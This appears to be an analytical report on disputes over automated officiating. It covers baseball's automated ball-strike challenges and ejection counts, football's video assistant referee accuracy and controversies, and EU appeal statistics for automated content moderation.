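The overall fall in ejections looks well supported. The umpiring website Close Call Sports (2026), which logs each ejection and the reason for it, counted 174 in 2025, one more than Grab Some Pine, and 121 by 25 September 2026. Another ejection on the last day of the 2026 season brings that year's total to at least 122, again one more than Grab Some Pine. MLB's figure of 161 for 2025 is about a dozen lower than either site's, so the league presumably leaves out some ejections that the sites include.

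The split between plate and base umpires is a little less certain, because box scores sometimes name the wrong umpire. Close Call Sports found from video that one box score in July credited the plate umpire with an ejection the second-base umpire had made. But Close Call Sports' own reports show much the same split. Base umpires made 33 of the 68 ejections it logged from opening weekend to 19 May and from 5 August to 25 September.

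It is harder to say how much of the change the system caused. Every team got it at once, so there was no control group. Ejections were also already falling. MLB counted 189 in 2024 and 161 in 2025, a 15% drop with no challenges. If ejections had fallen another 15% without the system, the box-score total would have gone from 173 to about 147, and the system would account for only half of the fall in 2026.

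A general decline does not explain why plate umpires benefited so much more, though. The share of ejections over balls and strikes barely changed between 2024 and 2025, from 60.3% to 61.5%. The plate umpires' share of ejections fell from 80% in 2025 to 50% in 2026, and the challenge system is by far the most likely reason.

The rise in ejections by base umpires is weaker evidence that arguments moved, because an umpire's position doesn't show what the argument was about. Of the 33 ejections by base umpires in the Close Call Sports reports, 12 were over check swings, in which a batter starts to swing and tries to stop. Six were for fighting or throwing at batters, which have nothing to do with the strike zone. The 34 ejections in 2025 may also have been unusually few.

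Between 13 and 25 September 2025, Close Call Sports logged 11 ejections, eight over pitch location and three over check swings. On the same dates in 2026 it logged four, none over pitch location and one over a check swing. Two weeks is a short period, but ejections over pitch location disappeared without a rise in ejections over check swings.

If umpires also put up with more arguing in 2026, the figures would overstate how far tempers had cooled.

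### The arguments that were left

On 28 March players challenged eight of C.B. Bucknor's calls in a game between Boston and Cincinnati, and the system overturned six. That was the worst result of any umpire in the opening days, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Through MLB's first weekend, Salvador Perez and the Royals are ABS winners* (2026). Bucknor also made the season's first ejection in that game. He threw out Boston's manager, Alex Cora, for arguing about a check swing rather than any of the challenged pitches, as Close Call Sports recorded.

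A check swing is one the batter starts and then tries to stop. If he goes too far before stopping, the pitch is a strike even if it was outside the strike zone. The rulebook has no measurable definition of "too far", and the challenge system does not cover the call. Check swings led to 17 of the 68 ejections. San Francisco's manager, Tony Vitello, was ejected over one on the last day of the season.

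Check-swing calls may soon be automated too. Since early May, players have been able to challenge them in the Pacific Coast League, one of the two leagues in Triple-A, the highest level of the minors. Bat-tracking cameras are used to determine whether the head of the bat got more than 45 degrees past the handle, according to Grab Some Pine. MLB would need to pick a similar threshold before it could use the cameras, and players could then argue about the number. If the other Triple-A league kept the old procedure, it could serve as a control group for comparing ejections, which the majors lacked.

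Disputes over whether a challenge came in time are new. A player has roughly two seconds to challenge, or until the end of the play if the ball is still live. The umpire who made the call decides whether the challenge came in time, so he can block an automated review of his own call.

Before the season, Minnesota manager Derek Shelton predicted that trouble would start once teams ran out of challenges. On 29 March he became the first manager ejected over the new system, complaining that a Baltimore pitcher had waited too long to ask for a review, according to Close Call Sports. The review had turned a walk into a strikeout.

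At least ten more ejections followed challenges that umpires refused to allow. Close Call Sports thought the umpire was wrong in most of these cases. It reported that in April an umpire rejected a Tampa Bay catcher's 13th-inning challenge as too late, although the pitcher had already asked in time. In July umpire Jeremie Rehak refused to let San Diego challenge a strike call that the cameras could have corrected in seconds. The pitch had passed about three inches below the zone, and Rehak ejected a coach and the manager after the refusal.

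These 11 ejections are the clearest cases of displaced disputes, because the arguments behind them could not have happened in 2025. They equal about a seventh of the drop in ejections by plate umpires. The check-swing arguments may just be old disputes that the machine did not affect.

Ejections over the location of a pitch did not stop completely. Five of the 68 were of this kind, and at least four more came between late May and early August. The five show several ways in which a challenge system can leave someone angry:

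- On 1 May, Miami had used up its challenges when the umpire called Kyle Stowers out on strikes in the ninth inning, with the team one run behind. The umpire ejected Stowers and his manager. According to Close Call Sports, the pitch was a strike, but Miami had no way to ask.
- In April and August, a Yankees coach and then the Yankees' manager argued about pitches that their players had chosen not to challenge.
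- On 22 August, Pittsburgh's catcher successfully challenged a pitch that the umpire had called a ball, which struck out the Dodgers' Mookie Betts. The umpire ejected the Pittsburgh pitcher, Camilo Doval, for arguing about balls and strikes anyway.

None of the 68 ejections was for claiming that the cameras had misread a pitch, the kind of error that troubled critics of Hawk-Eye in tennis. ABS made thousands of rulings, some decided by fractions of an inch, so this is good evidence that machines settle disputes, at least on the field.

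### Where is the strike zone?

Some people also disagreed about what the machine should measure. The plate is 17 inches deep, so a pitch travels 8.5 inches from the plate's front edge to the middle, where ABS measures it. A ball coming down at seven degrees drops about an inch over that distance, so it can be in the zone at the front of the plate and below the zone by the middle.

In August, the umpire called Joc Pederson of Texas out on a low changeup and refused his challenge. According to Close Call Sports, the pitch clipped the bottom of the zone by about half an inch at the front of the plate but had dropped out of it by the middle. The call was right by the standard many people had used until 2026, but wrong by the new one, which judges the pitch at the middle of the plate. Pederson was later ejected from the dugout after the opposing catcher had several challenges accepted.

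A solid zone that covered the whole plate would count such a pitch as a strike. In *MLB Ejection 001*, a discussion on an umpires' forum, one poster asked whether a three-dimensional system would have been so difficult to build. He guessed that the flat zone would overturn far fewer good strikes than bad misses of two inches or more. Another poster disagreed and predicted that hitters would learn to exploit pitches that only the flat zone excludes.

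The zone also depends on the batter's height, which MLB measures without cleats. A one-inch error in that measurement would move the top of the zone by just over half an inch and the bottom by just over a quarter of an inch. A batter measured too short would get a slightly smaller zone, which would help him against high pitches, but slightly lower pitches would also count as strikes.

Before ABS, the rulebook zone depended on how the batter stood when he was ready to swing. Now it depends on his height, so a batter who crouches has the same zone as an equally tall batter who stands upright, and high strikes will seem higher to him. Players cannot challenge the height measurement during a game. But none of the 68 ejections was over a batter's height, perhaps because an error in measuring it would affect every pitch slightly and wouldn't produce a single outrageous call to argue about.

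### Redefining the strike

Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) explains how the new zone changed the way one website grades umpires. The site had used a flat zone at the front of the plate. Because other versions of the strike zone were also reasonable, it allowed a tolerance and marked a call as wrong only when it was almost certainly a mistake.

For 2026 the site adopted the ABS zone and dropped the tolerance. It argued that if the system can overturn an umpire, the system's zone now defines a strike. Philosophers of sport had discussed this redefinition with human umpires in mind. Before 2026 a fan could reasonably say that a pitch half an inch outside was a strike because umpires had always called it one. The new definition leaves much less room for that argument.

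The change also makes umpires look less accurate. The site estimated that removing the tolerance would add about 1.5 wrong calls per 100 pitches and that moving to the ABS zone would add another 0.5. An umpire who scored 94% in 2025 might score 92% in 2026 for the same calls, which is a third more recorded mistakes. The site left its older scores unchanged and warned that comparisons over time had become difficult. A drop in accuracy between the two seasons may therefore come partly or entirely from the new scale.

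The argument for adopting the zone is stronger than the argument for dropping the tolerance altogether. MLB can set the zone's width at 17 inches by rule, but cameras still have to measure where each ball went. The site's old tolerance mainly covered doubt about where the zone was. Doubt about the ball's position is smaller but remains, so it would make sense to keep a narrower tolerance for grading umpires, even though calls during a game must be an immediate yes or no.

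Close Call Sports kept a margin of roughly half an inch in the umpire's favour. In May it judged that a strike called on Pittsburgh's Brandon Lowe was wrong by 0.24 inches, although the pitch was about three-quarters of an inch below the zone at the front of the plate. A pitch that missed the zone by a quarter of an inch could therefore count as a correct strike call there and a mistake on a website with no margin.

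### How players and umpires changed

Players treated challenges as a skill to learn. Yankees manager Aaron Boone compared it to a new muscle, and a Tampa Bay catcher called it "its own game inside the game" in theScore's *The Tigers, led by catcher Dillon Dingler, have been baseball's best*. Overall success rates did not improve much. Catchers had won 59.4% of their challenges when the league had made 4,452 in total, and they finished the season at 59%. Batters' success rate rose from 47.4% to 49%. Rates varied far more between individual players. Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges, while Milwaukee's William Contreras, who made more than any other catcher, won 57%.

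The system also seems to have affected pitches that nobody challenged. Joe Espada, Houston's manager, told the Associated Press that hitters had become more selective and that pitchers had to throw more aggressively in the zone. That makes sense if a batter can expect to win a review of a pitch just off the plate, but it is one manager's impression.

Umpires may have started adjusting before ABS arrived. The sports site FanSided reported that they called fewer borderline strikes in 2025 than in earlier years, and linked the change to the coming challenges. If so, 2025 is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of ABS, which may have caused some of that year's fall in ejections. The smaller zone could also have increased ejections, since it annoys pitchers even though it pleases batters. Umpire Scorecards also found early signs in 2026 that umpires were moving towards the new zone.

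Umpires may even have overcorrected and begun calling too many balls. In the first 4,452 challenges, pitchers and catchers got 1,395 balls changed to strikes, while batters got only 978 strikes changed to balls. Tennis officials shifted similarly under review, towards the mistake that was easier to correct. But catchers have a better view than batters and won more of their challenges, so the imbalance could appear even if umpires wrongly called equal numbers of balls and strikes. A count of every wrong call, including those nobody challenged, would show which explanation is right.

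## Why does video refereeing still cause disputes in football?

The video assistant referee (VAR) watches the match on screens with one or more assistants. Cameras and software measure a few things for the VAR, mainly whether a player was offside and whether the ball crossed the goal line, but people still judge fouls and handballs by eye. Baseball's machine took over the calls that had caused most of the ejections, whereas football referees who go to the monitor beside the pitch are usually reviewing a possible penalty, which no instrument can measure.

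### From the first decision to the monitor

The International Football Association Board (IFAB) writes the laws of football. Under IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*, a review in the 2026/27 season works like this:

1. The referee makes a decision as if there were no VAR. Letting play continue counts as a decision.
2. The VAR checks the footage of every goal, possible penalty and possible direct red card. If nothing looks wrong, the VAR usually stays silent.
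3. If the footage suggests a "clear and obvious error", or a serious incident that the officials missed, the VAR recommends a review.
4. On a question of fact, such as where a foul took place, the referee can simply take the VAR's word. On a question of judgement, the referee normally goes to the monitor and watches the replay.
5. The referee makes the final decision.

Players and coaches cannot request a review, so a captain cannot waste one, as Australia's cricket captain did in 2013. Reviews have no time limit, but once play has restarted, the referee can review an earlier incident only for mistaken identity or a few sending-off offences such as violent conduct.

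When IFAB approved live experiments with VAR in 2016, its aim was "NOT to achieve 100% accuracy", because it did not want to destroy the flow and emotions of the game, according to its *VARs Experiment Protocol (Summary)*. The protocol originally covered goals, penalties, direct red cards and cases where the referee had punished the wrong player.

Each gap in the list of decisions open to VAR review can produce a dispute. In February 2026 a Juventus player made minimal contact with an Inter Milan player, who exaggerated it and fell. The referee sent the Juventus player off with a second yellow card, and VAR could not intervene because second yellows were not on the list. IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026) let VAR review a red card that follows a clearly wrong second yellow, and let competitions correct an obviously wrong corner if this causes no delay. VAR still cannot recommend a second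 yellow card that the referee failed to show. Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci (2026), in *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing*, recount that even after the rule changed, the head of Italy's referees warned against using more technology.

| Question | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Did the whole ball cross the goal line? | Goal-line technology | The system signals the referee |
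| Was the attacker in an offside position? | Tracking cameras and software | A video official checks the measurement and tells the referee |
| Did an offside player interfere with an opponent? | Replay | The referee, usually at the monitor |
| Was it a foul or a handball? | Replay | The referee, usually at the monitor |

With semi-automated offside technology (second row), software tracks the players' bodies and works out the offside line, and a person confirms the result. In competitions without it, an official picks a frame of video and places the lines by hand.

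### What the accuracy figures count

The best-known study of VAR's accuracy, by Spitz and colleagues, covered 2,195 matches in 13 countries during the 2016/17 and 2017/18 seasons. VARs made 9,732 checks, which led to 795 reviews. The share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% before VAR intervened to 98.3% afterwards, so the number of mistakes fell by nearly four-fifths.

The study counted only the four kinds of incident that VAR could then review. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, explain that panels of five to ten referees set the reference standard, and the researchers left out "grey zone" incidents on which the panel did not fully agree. This exclusion was sensible, but it removed the incidents people are most likely to argue about.

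If 100 of every 1,000 incidents are in the grey zone, VAR would cut mistakes among the other 900 from about 71 to 15. The number of decisions that somebody could reasonably contest, including the grey-zone incidents, would fall from 171 to 115. That is a drop of a third, compared with four-fifths for mistakes alone. IFAB helped pay for the research, but other counts point the same way, including those in the Premier League's *VAR getting us more right decisions but fan experience can improve* and the Scottish FA's *VAR Independent Review Panel (IRP) mid-season update*.

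| Competition | Who judged the decisions | Correct before VAR | Correct with VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 countries, 2016–18 | Panels of referees | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| English Premier League | A panel that includes former players | 82% | 96% |
| Scottish Premiership | The federation's own refereeing department | 89.3% | 97.6% |

According to UEFA, European football's governing body, "game-changing" mistakes in European club and international competitions fell from one every 2.4 matches to one every 16. VAR almost certainly corrects far more mistakes than it causes.

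The starting points differ by ten percentage points, though, and English referees are probably not that much worse than everybody else's. The English panel may simply be stricter or have reviewed harder incidents. In Scotland, a separate panel of former players, managers and coaches found 16 wrong outcomes by mid-season. That number can't be compared directly with the 97.6%, because the panel reviewed only incidents that it requested or that others submitted.

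### Did players argue less?

Studies of VAR mostly count goals, fouls and cards, so they are a poor guide to whether players accept decisions. Baseball's ejection reports, by contrast, show what each argument was about.

Işın and Yi (2024), in *Does video assistant referee technology change the magnitude and direction of home*, compared 1,838 Turkish matches with and without VAR. Fouls fell for both home and away teams, but yellow and red cards did not change significantly. Samuel, Galily and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event*, reported that both fouls and yellow cards fell in 1,024 Italian and German matches. Players may tackle more carefully when they know they are on camera, which would explain both results even if disputes were just as common.

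*Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions* (2024), an Israeli study, reports that within a match, referees showed twice as many yellow cards per minute after an intervention as before it, while the rate of fouls did not change. Players may have been angrier, or referees may have become stricter after a public correction. The totals combine yellow cards for arguing with those for late tackles, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

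VAR does not seem to have changed results much. In *Meta-analysis of the effects of VAR on goals scored and home advantage* (2024), Rogerson, Knight and colleagues compared the last season without VAR and the first full season with it across 20 competitions and 9,076 matches. Matches averaged 2.9 goals in both periods. The home side's average advantage shrank by only 0.02 goals, which could easily be chance.

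This weakens the complaint that VAR reduces the number of goals. It is weaker evidence on whether VAR makes referees fairer, because home teams also benefit from familiar surroundings and less travel. In *Effects of the Video Assistant Referee on Games in the Bundesliga*, Böttger and Vischer (2024) tested for bias more directly, using 1,880 reviewed incidents from Germany's top two divisions, and concluded that VAR counteracts referees' bias only to a limited extent.

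### Offside at 50 frames a second

An attacker is in an offside position if he is nearer the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball. Arms don't count. An official working from video therefore has to choose the right frame, find the foremost part of each player that counts, and place a line there. This is difficult at the shoulder because the sleeve hides where the arm begins.

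The choice of frame can matter more. Suppose the camera takes 50 frames a second, and an attacker running forward and a defender stepping up have a combined speed of 10 metres a second. Their relative position changes by 20 cm between frames. The ball will usually be played between frames, so even the nearest frame can be up to a hundredth of a second early or late, an error of up to 10 cm in either direction.

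If every moment in that range is equally likely, an attacker who appears 3 cm offside in the nearest frame has a 35% chance of having been onside. At 8 cm, the chance is 10%. A fan who freezes the broadcast one frame earlier would see the first attacker 17 cm onside and could reasonably feel cheated.

In its first Premier League season, VAR ruled out over 34 goals for offside. The psychologist George Mather wrote afterwards, in *A Step to VAR* (2020), that the positions officials read from live television pictures are likely to be off by several centimetres.

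A league can allow for the error by drawing thick lines and treating the attacker as onside if the lines overlap, an approach the Premier League adopted in 2021. The dispute then moves to the edge of the tolerance band, as it does with umpire's call in cricket, but in football the attacker always gets the benefit of the doubt. In the 50-frame example, a 5 cm tolerance would be too small, because an attacker measured just outside the band would still have about a one in four chance of having been onside.

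Newer tracking removes most of this error. The sensor in the 2026 World Cup ball can time the kick to within about a thousandth of a second, which at the same closing speed leaves an error of about 1 cm in the players' relative positions. Software can estimate where the players were between frames, so nobody has to choose a frame or mark a shoulder by hand. But it must still locate a boot or a knee from camera images, and a swinging foot is harder to locate than a running body.

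Someone also has to define the moment of the pass, because a boot stays in contact with the ball for roughly a hundredth of a second, long enough for these players to move another 10 cm. Officials use the first contact by convention, and a faster camera could not have shown that this was the right moment to choose.

### When the facts are not enough

UEFA's *Factual decisions* describes corrections of fact as "quick and rarely controversial" because the referee has nothing to weigh up. That is plausible for most of them, such as whether the ball was out of play. But UEFA gives no figures, and Croatia's disallowed goal against Portugal was a factual decision that became one of the biggest controversies of the World Cup.

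Some of the factual disputes at that tournament were about evidence the public could not see. When Switzerland won a penalty review against Qatar, viewers never saw the usual offside graphic, and FIFA later blamed a technical problem. In England's quarter-final win over Norway, a goal stood although the ball seemed to have hit an overhead cable earlier in the move. Karanasios and colleagues report that FIFA relied on the ball's sensor. FIFA may well have been right in both cases, but viewers could not check.

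Offside decisions sometimes depend on more than measuring where a player was. A player in an offside position commits an offence only by getting involved, for instance by touching the ball or interfering with an opponent. In September 2026, VAR intervened to award a goal in the Manchester derby because Erling Haaland had been onside, although his teammate Enzo Fernández had been in an offside position. *Premier League Manchester Derby Offside Error* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Premier League's review panel unanimously ruled that the VAR should have recommended a review of whether Fernández had committed an offence. Nobody disputed where either player was, so a more precise offside line would not have helped.

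Handball and fouls have no equivalent of the offside line. Under the law, referees must judge whether an arm made the body "unnaturally bigger", or whether a challenge was careless or reckless. More cameras can show that contact took place, but two people can watch the same contact and still disagree about whether it was a foul.

### What the referee sees at the monitor

Slow-motion replay can also make a foul look worse. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, 88 elite referees from five countries watched 60 clips of tackles and judged how serious and how intentional each one was. They chose harsher punishments when the clips were in slow motion, according to an article from Western University by Angela Schneider and Guanpeng Zhou.

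Schneider and Zhou want referees to use slow motion only to confirm contact and to judge its force at normal speed. This is close to IFAB's guidance, which says that slow motion should "in general" be used only for facts. Such guidance is easier to follow for speed than for camera angle, because no single angle is the natural one. The VAR chooses the angle and speed that the referee sees first, usually after concluding that the referee made a mistake, though the referee can ask for others.

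That may help explain why referees rarely stand by their first decision after checking the monitor. Walker and colleagues found 250 visits to the monitor in four Premier League seasons (1,520 matches). In five of these, the referee had not seen the incident the first time. Referees changed their decision in 233 of the other 245 cases, or 95%. Of those 245 cases, 146 were about penalties.

A rate of 95% could mean that VARs recommend a review only when the mistake is clear, or that referees find it hard to overrule a colleague who has better footage. The review panel's verdicts support the first explanation. The panel found only three wrong interventions in 2025/26, while the earlier seasons averaged about 60 monitor visits each. Deference may still matter in some cases. Walker and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which referees were more likely to dismiss recommendations from younger and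 lower-ranked VARs, although those VARs also intervened more often and may have had weaker grounds for doing so.

Sending the referee to the monitor is also meant to make decisions easier to accept. David Elleray, then IFAB's technical director, said that players "tend to accept" a changed decision when the referee has looked at the replay himself, according to FIFA's *VAR discussed at IFAB media briefing*. The protocol allows a visit even for a factual question if it will help to "sell" the decision.

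### Wrong, but not clearly wrong

Under the video assistant referee (VAR) system, a referee's mistake stands unless it is "clear and obvious", and no instrument sets that threshold. The VAR can therefore be right to leave a wrong decision alone.

The Premier League explains that its Key Match Incidents panel votes first on whether the referee was right and, if not, on whether the error was clear enough for VAR to correct. The panel has five members: three former players or coaches, one representative of the league and one of the referees' organisation. In the same round as the Manchester derby, it found that a penalty for Ezri Konsa's challenge on Dan Ballard was wrong but not clearly wrong. The team that conceded the penalty therefore had official confirmation both that it should not have been given and that VAR was right not to intervene.

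The panel found 25 VAR errors in 2025/26, up from 18 the season before, according to Adom Online, which carried the BBC's report. That is about one every 15 matches. Only three were wrong interventions; in the other 22 cases, VAR should have intervened but didn't. The longer trend is better. The BBC's *VAR Errors Increase* (2026) records 13 errors by the halfway point of the season, compared with 20 at the same stage of 2023/24 and 23 in 2022/23.

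Several recent errors involved holding, including two missed penalties announced together in spring 2026. Babalola (2026) reports in *EPL* that the panel decided in November that Liverpool should have had a penalty when an Arsenal defender pulled back Alexander Isak. Holding is common in a crowded penalty area, and referees ignore most of it, so a VAR has to decide how much is too much and then whether the referee was clearly wrong to allow it.

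A lower threshold would catch more of these fouls but also mean more stoppages and more arguments about marginal contact. UEFA and FIFA use the same wording for the test but do not agree on where to set the threshold. "I believe we forgot the reason why VAR was introduced," UEFA's refereeing director, Roberto Rosetti, said in Canadian Press' *Let's avoid microscopic VAR intervention, says UEFA referees' chief* (2026). That summer the refereeing chiefs of all 55 European associations agreed that VAR should not re-referee matches and that a long review is often a sign that the original decision was not clearly wrong, according to UEFA's *European football aligns on refereeing matters ahead of 2026/27 season*. FIFA had used VAR more freely at the World Cup, as Foot Africa's *UEFA issues new guidelines for VAR use* points out.

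### How far back can a review go?

Before cancelling a goal for an earlier foul, officials have to decide whether the foul was part of the same attack. The results of two knockout matches at the 2026 World Cup depended on this decision.

In the round of 16, Egypt were leading Argentina 1–0 when Mostafa Ziko scored in the 58th minute. VAR recommended a review because Marwan Attia had stepped on Lisandro Martínez's foot more than 80 metres from the goal. The referee disallowed the goal, and Argentina won 3–2. Western University's account gives the time between the foul and the goal as 17 seconds in one place and nearly a minute in another. FIFA sets no time or distance limit on an attack.

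Two former referees disagreed about the decision, though both views were consistent with Attia having stepped on Martínez. Chris Foy thought the play was one continuous move because the ball had kept travelling forward. Mark Clattenburg thought too much time and distance had passed.

As Norway waited to take a corner in the quarter-final against England, Haaland pushed Elliot Anderson to the ground, and Torbjørn Heggem scored from a rebound moments later. On 31 May, IFAB (2026) had issued a clarification for the World Cup that allowed VAR to act on a clear attacking foul before a corner or free kick if it directly affected a goal. The referee cancelled the goal and ordered the corner to be retaken. Norway lost 2–1 after extra time. Some people then asked why the review had started with the push and left out the two players' earlier jostling.

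The same limit had affected Everton a few months earlier. They were leading Manchester City 3–2 when Bernardo Silva held back Merlin Röhl at an Everton corner. The VAR decided that he could not intervene because the holding had happened before the kick. The review panel thought Everton should have had a penalty, according to BBC's *Three more VAR errors confirmed by Premier League panel*. IFAB's clarification would not have helped Everton, because it covers only fouls by the attacking team.

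Schneider and Zhou suggest that a review should go back only to the last point at which possession, positions and the chance to challenge for the ball had "genuinely reset". They also want FIFA to publish a note after each important review with the time, the distance and the reason for intervening. Such a note would have cleared up how long before Ziko's goal the foul took place, but it would not have settled the argument between Foy and Clattenburg over whether play had reset. A fixed limit of, for example, 15 seconds would be easier to apply, but teams would complain when a goal was cancelled for a foul 14 seconds earlier.

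### The campaigns to abolish it

Supporters are divided over VAR. Rogerson and colleagues summarise research that found high trust in VAR and a belief that it has made football fairer, with younger Premier League fans more positive than older ones. The same research found complaints that VAR interrupts the game and takes away fans' opportunities to debate, which makes settling the argument a drawback for those fans. Böttger and Vischer cite an analysis of Twitter posts about the Premier League in which attitudes were mostly negative, but people are more likely to post about a decision that angered them than about one they accepted.

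Premier League clubs voted unanimously for VAR in November 2018. In 2024 Wolverhampton Wanderers proposed scrapping it, arguing that a small gain in accuracy was not worth the damage to the spirit of the game. The other 19 clubs voted to keep it. The league replied that VAR produced more correct decisions and promised to improve it. The Premier League's *What VAR cannot do / Threshold for intervention* (2024) lists "Stop the debates about subjective calls" among the things VAR cannot do.

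Opponents of VAR did better in Scandinavia, where members control most clubs and supporters can vote on club policy. Sweden's football association dropped its plans for VAR in 2024 after a majority of clubs came out against it. Norway introduced VAR in 2023, and fans protested by throwing fishcakes onto the pitch. In January 2025 the clubs in its top two divisions voted 19 to 13 to recommend dropping it, but the federation's wider assembly decided that March to keep it. A Swedish supporter could vote against VAR to preserve spontaneous goal celebrations without believing that it made bad decisions, so better cameras would not have changed that vote.

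English football has responded to criticism mainly by explaining more. In 2025/26 referees began using the stadium loudspeakers to announce decisions they had made at the monitor, and in 2026/27 the league started publishing its panel's verdicts weekly. Clubs still want more explanation. On 1 December 2026, when VnExpress' *20 quyết định gây tranh cãi của trọng tài Ngoại hạng Anh* (2026) relayed the Daily Mail's list of 20 disputed decisions from the season so far, Manchester City were asking for an explanation of a handball decision involving Arsenal's Viktor Gyökeres.

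## What do appeals against automated content moderation show?

When a social media platform removes a post, often only the person who posted it finds out, so appeals are the main public evidence of disputes over automated moderation. Some of the best figures come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA), fully in force since February 2024, gives users a right to appeal and makes platforms report on their decisions.

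### One photo, from score to outside review

Suppose a photographer posts an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, which the platform's rules allow. The photo might go through these stages:

1. A classifier, which is software trained on examples that people have labelled, gives the photo a score for nudity, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The platform compares the score with its thresholds. It might automatically remove anything above 0.9, send anything between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human moderator, and leave the rest alone.
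3. The photo comes down. The platform must send the photographer a "statement of reasons" that names the law or the house rule behind the decision, as the European Commission explains. A copy goes into a public database.
4. The photographer complains to the platform. Article 20 of the DSA does not let the platform decide this complaint by automated means alone.
5. If the complaint fails, the photographer can choose a certified outside body to review the decision, usually for free. The body normally has 90 days to decide. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to accept the result.
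6. The photographer can also go to court.

In a similar case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's blurred nude photo. In December 2025 the photographer appealed to Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body certified in Ireland. It recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Facebook's owner, Meta, did so in March 2026. In its account of the case, the Centre doesn't say whether software or a person had removed the photo.

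People who report a post can use the same route if the platform refuses to remove it.

Even if scores are well calibrated, so that nine in ten photos scoring 0.9 really break the rules, a platform with a threshold of 0.9 will wrongly remove one in ten of the photos with that score. But the statement of reasons doesn't have to include the score or the threshold. If it leaves them out, the photographer can only argue that the photo was allowed, whereas Croatia's football federation could argue about whether a single hair's contact was enough.

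### How much of this is automated?

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3,804,771,378 statements of reasons from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had made 43% of the moderation decisions behind these statements fully automatically.

That percentage is a poor guide to social media. Maynard's analysis of the database found that Google Shopping files the large majority of the statements, almost all about product listings outside the marketplace's scope. The percentage is much higher on TikTok. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, cites the company's report for the first half of 2026. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in that period, 94.1% of them without any human review. It had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

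Some platforms may also be automating appeals, despite the ban in Article 20. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face online abuse, filed complaints with several platforms and timed the answers. In 2024 TikTok took exactly 30 minutes to answer 76% of them, according to HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025). X decided 88% of its complaints in less than an hour, although it says people oversee them all. These response times suggest automation but don't prove it. TikTok could, for example, have been sending out its moderators' decisions in half-hourly batches.

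Others have raised the same suspicion about Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. In January 2026, Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it enforces the ban on automated complaint decisions (*Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026). None of these sources gives a figure for how many appeals software decides alone.

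### Thirty per cent of what?

Over two years, EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports these figures as a success for users' rights, but they could also suggest that moderation is terrible. Neither interpretation can be justified without knowing how many decisions users did not appeal.

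The Commission's announcement did not give the total number of decisions, but the database allows a rough estimate because its published totals each cover six months. It held over 3.6 billion statements in February 2026, according to heise online's *50 million times right*, and 3.8 billion in September. At that rate, platforms would have made about 15 billion decisions in two years. Of those, users would have appealed about 1.1% and platforms would have reversed about 0.3%.

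This estimate could be well off because the pace may have changed and shopping listings inflate the total. If merchants seldom appeal when Google removes a listing, the share of appealed decisions on social media is higher than 1.1%. On TikTok and Meta alone, users challenged 16 million removals in the second half of 2024 and won 35% of the time, according to a Commission spokesperson in PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*.

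The 30% is an overturn rate, like the 50% in the example of 1,000 calls, not an error rate. The appeal figures don't show how many of the decisions that nobody appealed were wrong. If all of them were right, the error rate on the estimate above would be about 0.3%. If 2% of them were wrong, there would be nearly 300 million further mistakes, about six times as many as the platforms reversed.

Appeal outcomes also do not show who was right. A platform may reverse a decision because the user has explained a joke that the classifier could not have recognised, or because giving in is easy. Platforms judge these appeals themselves, so some of the 70% that failed may have had merit. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of moderation decisions under their own terms rather than the law, so in most cases the same company wrote the rule, ran the classifier and heard the first appeal.

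The Commission's figures don't show whether people win appeals more often against software than against human moderators, and neither do the reports that platforms file. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, has one table for appeals and another for automated moderation. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes the same division in the EU's template. If half of all appeals were against automated decisions, an overall reversal rate of 30% could mean that platforms reversed 45% of the appealed software decisions and 15% of the appealed human ones, or the other way around.

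### What an outside body found

Appeals Centre Europe gives a second opinion, outside the platforms' control, on whether a platform followed its own policies. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the material.

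| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the material | Centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform left up reported hate speech (included in the row above) | 1,433 | 70% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Centre disagreed with 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up reported hate speech, 74% of Instagram's, 61% of Facebook's and 58% of YouTube's. Three campaigning organisations supplied more than 1,000 of the cases about content left up, and they chose posts they believed broke the rules, so these percentages are not estimates of how much hate speech the platforms miss.

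Their cases are still useful because ordinary appeals seldom reveal posts that a classifier wrongly let through. The Slovak association digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups. Most were in Slovak, and according to the Centre they had either escaped automated filtering or never been assessed. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. This is decent evidence of a gap in the moderation of Slovak, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

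The Centre upheld the platform's decision in 69% of cases about misinformation left up and in about two-thirds of the suspensions it could examine.

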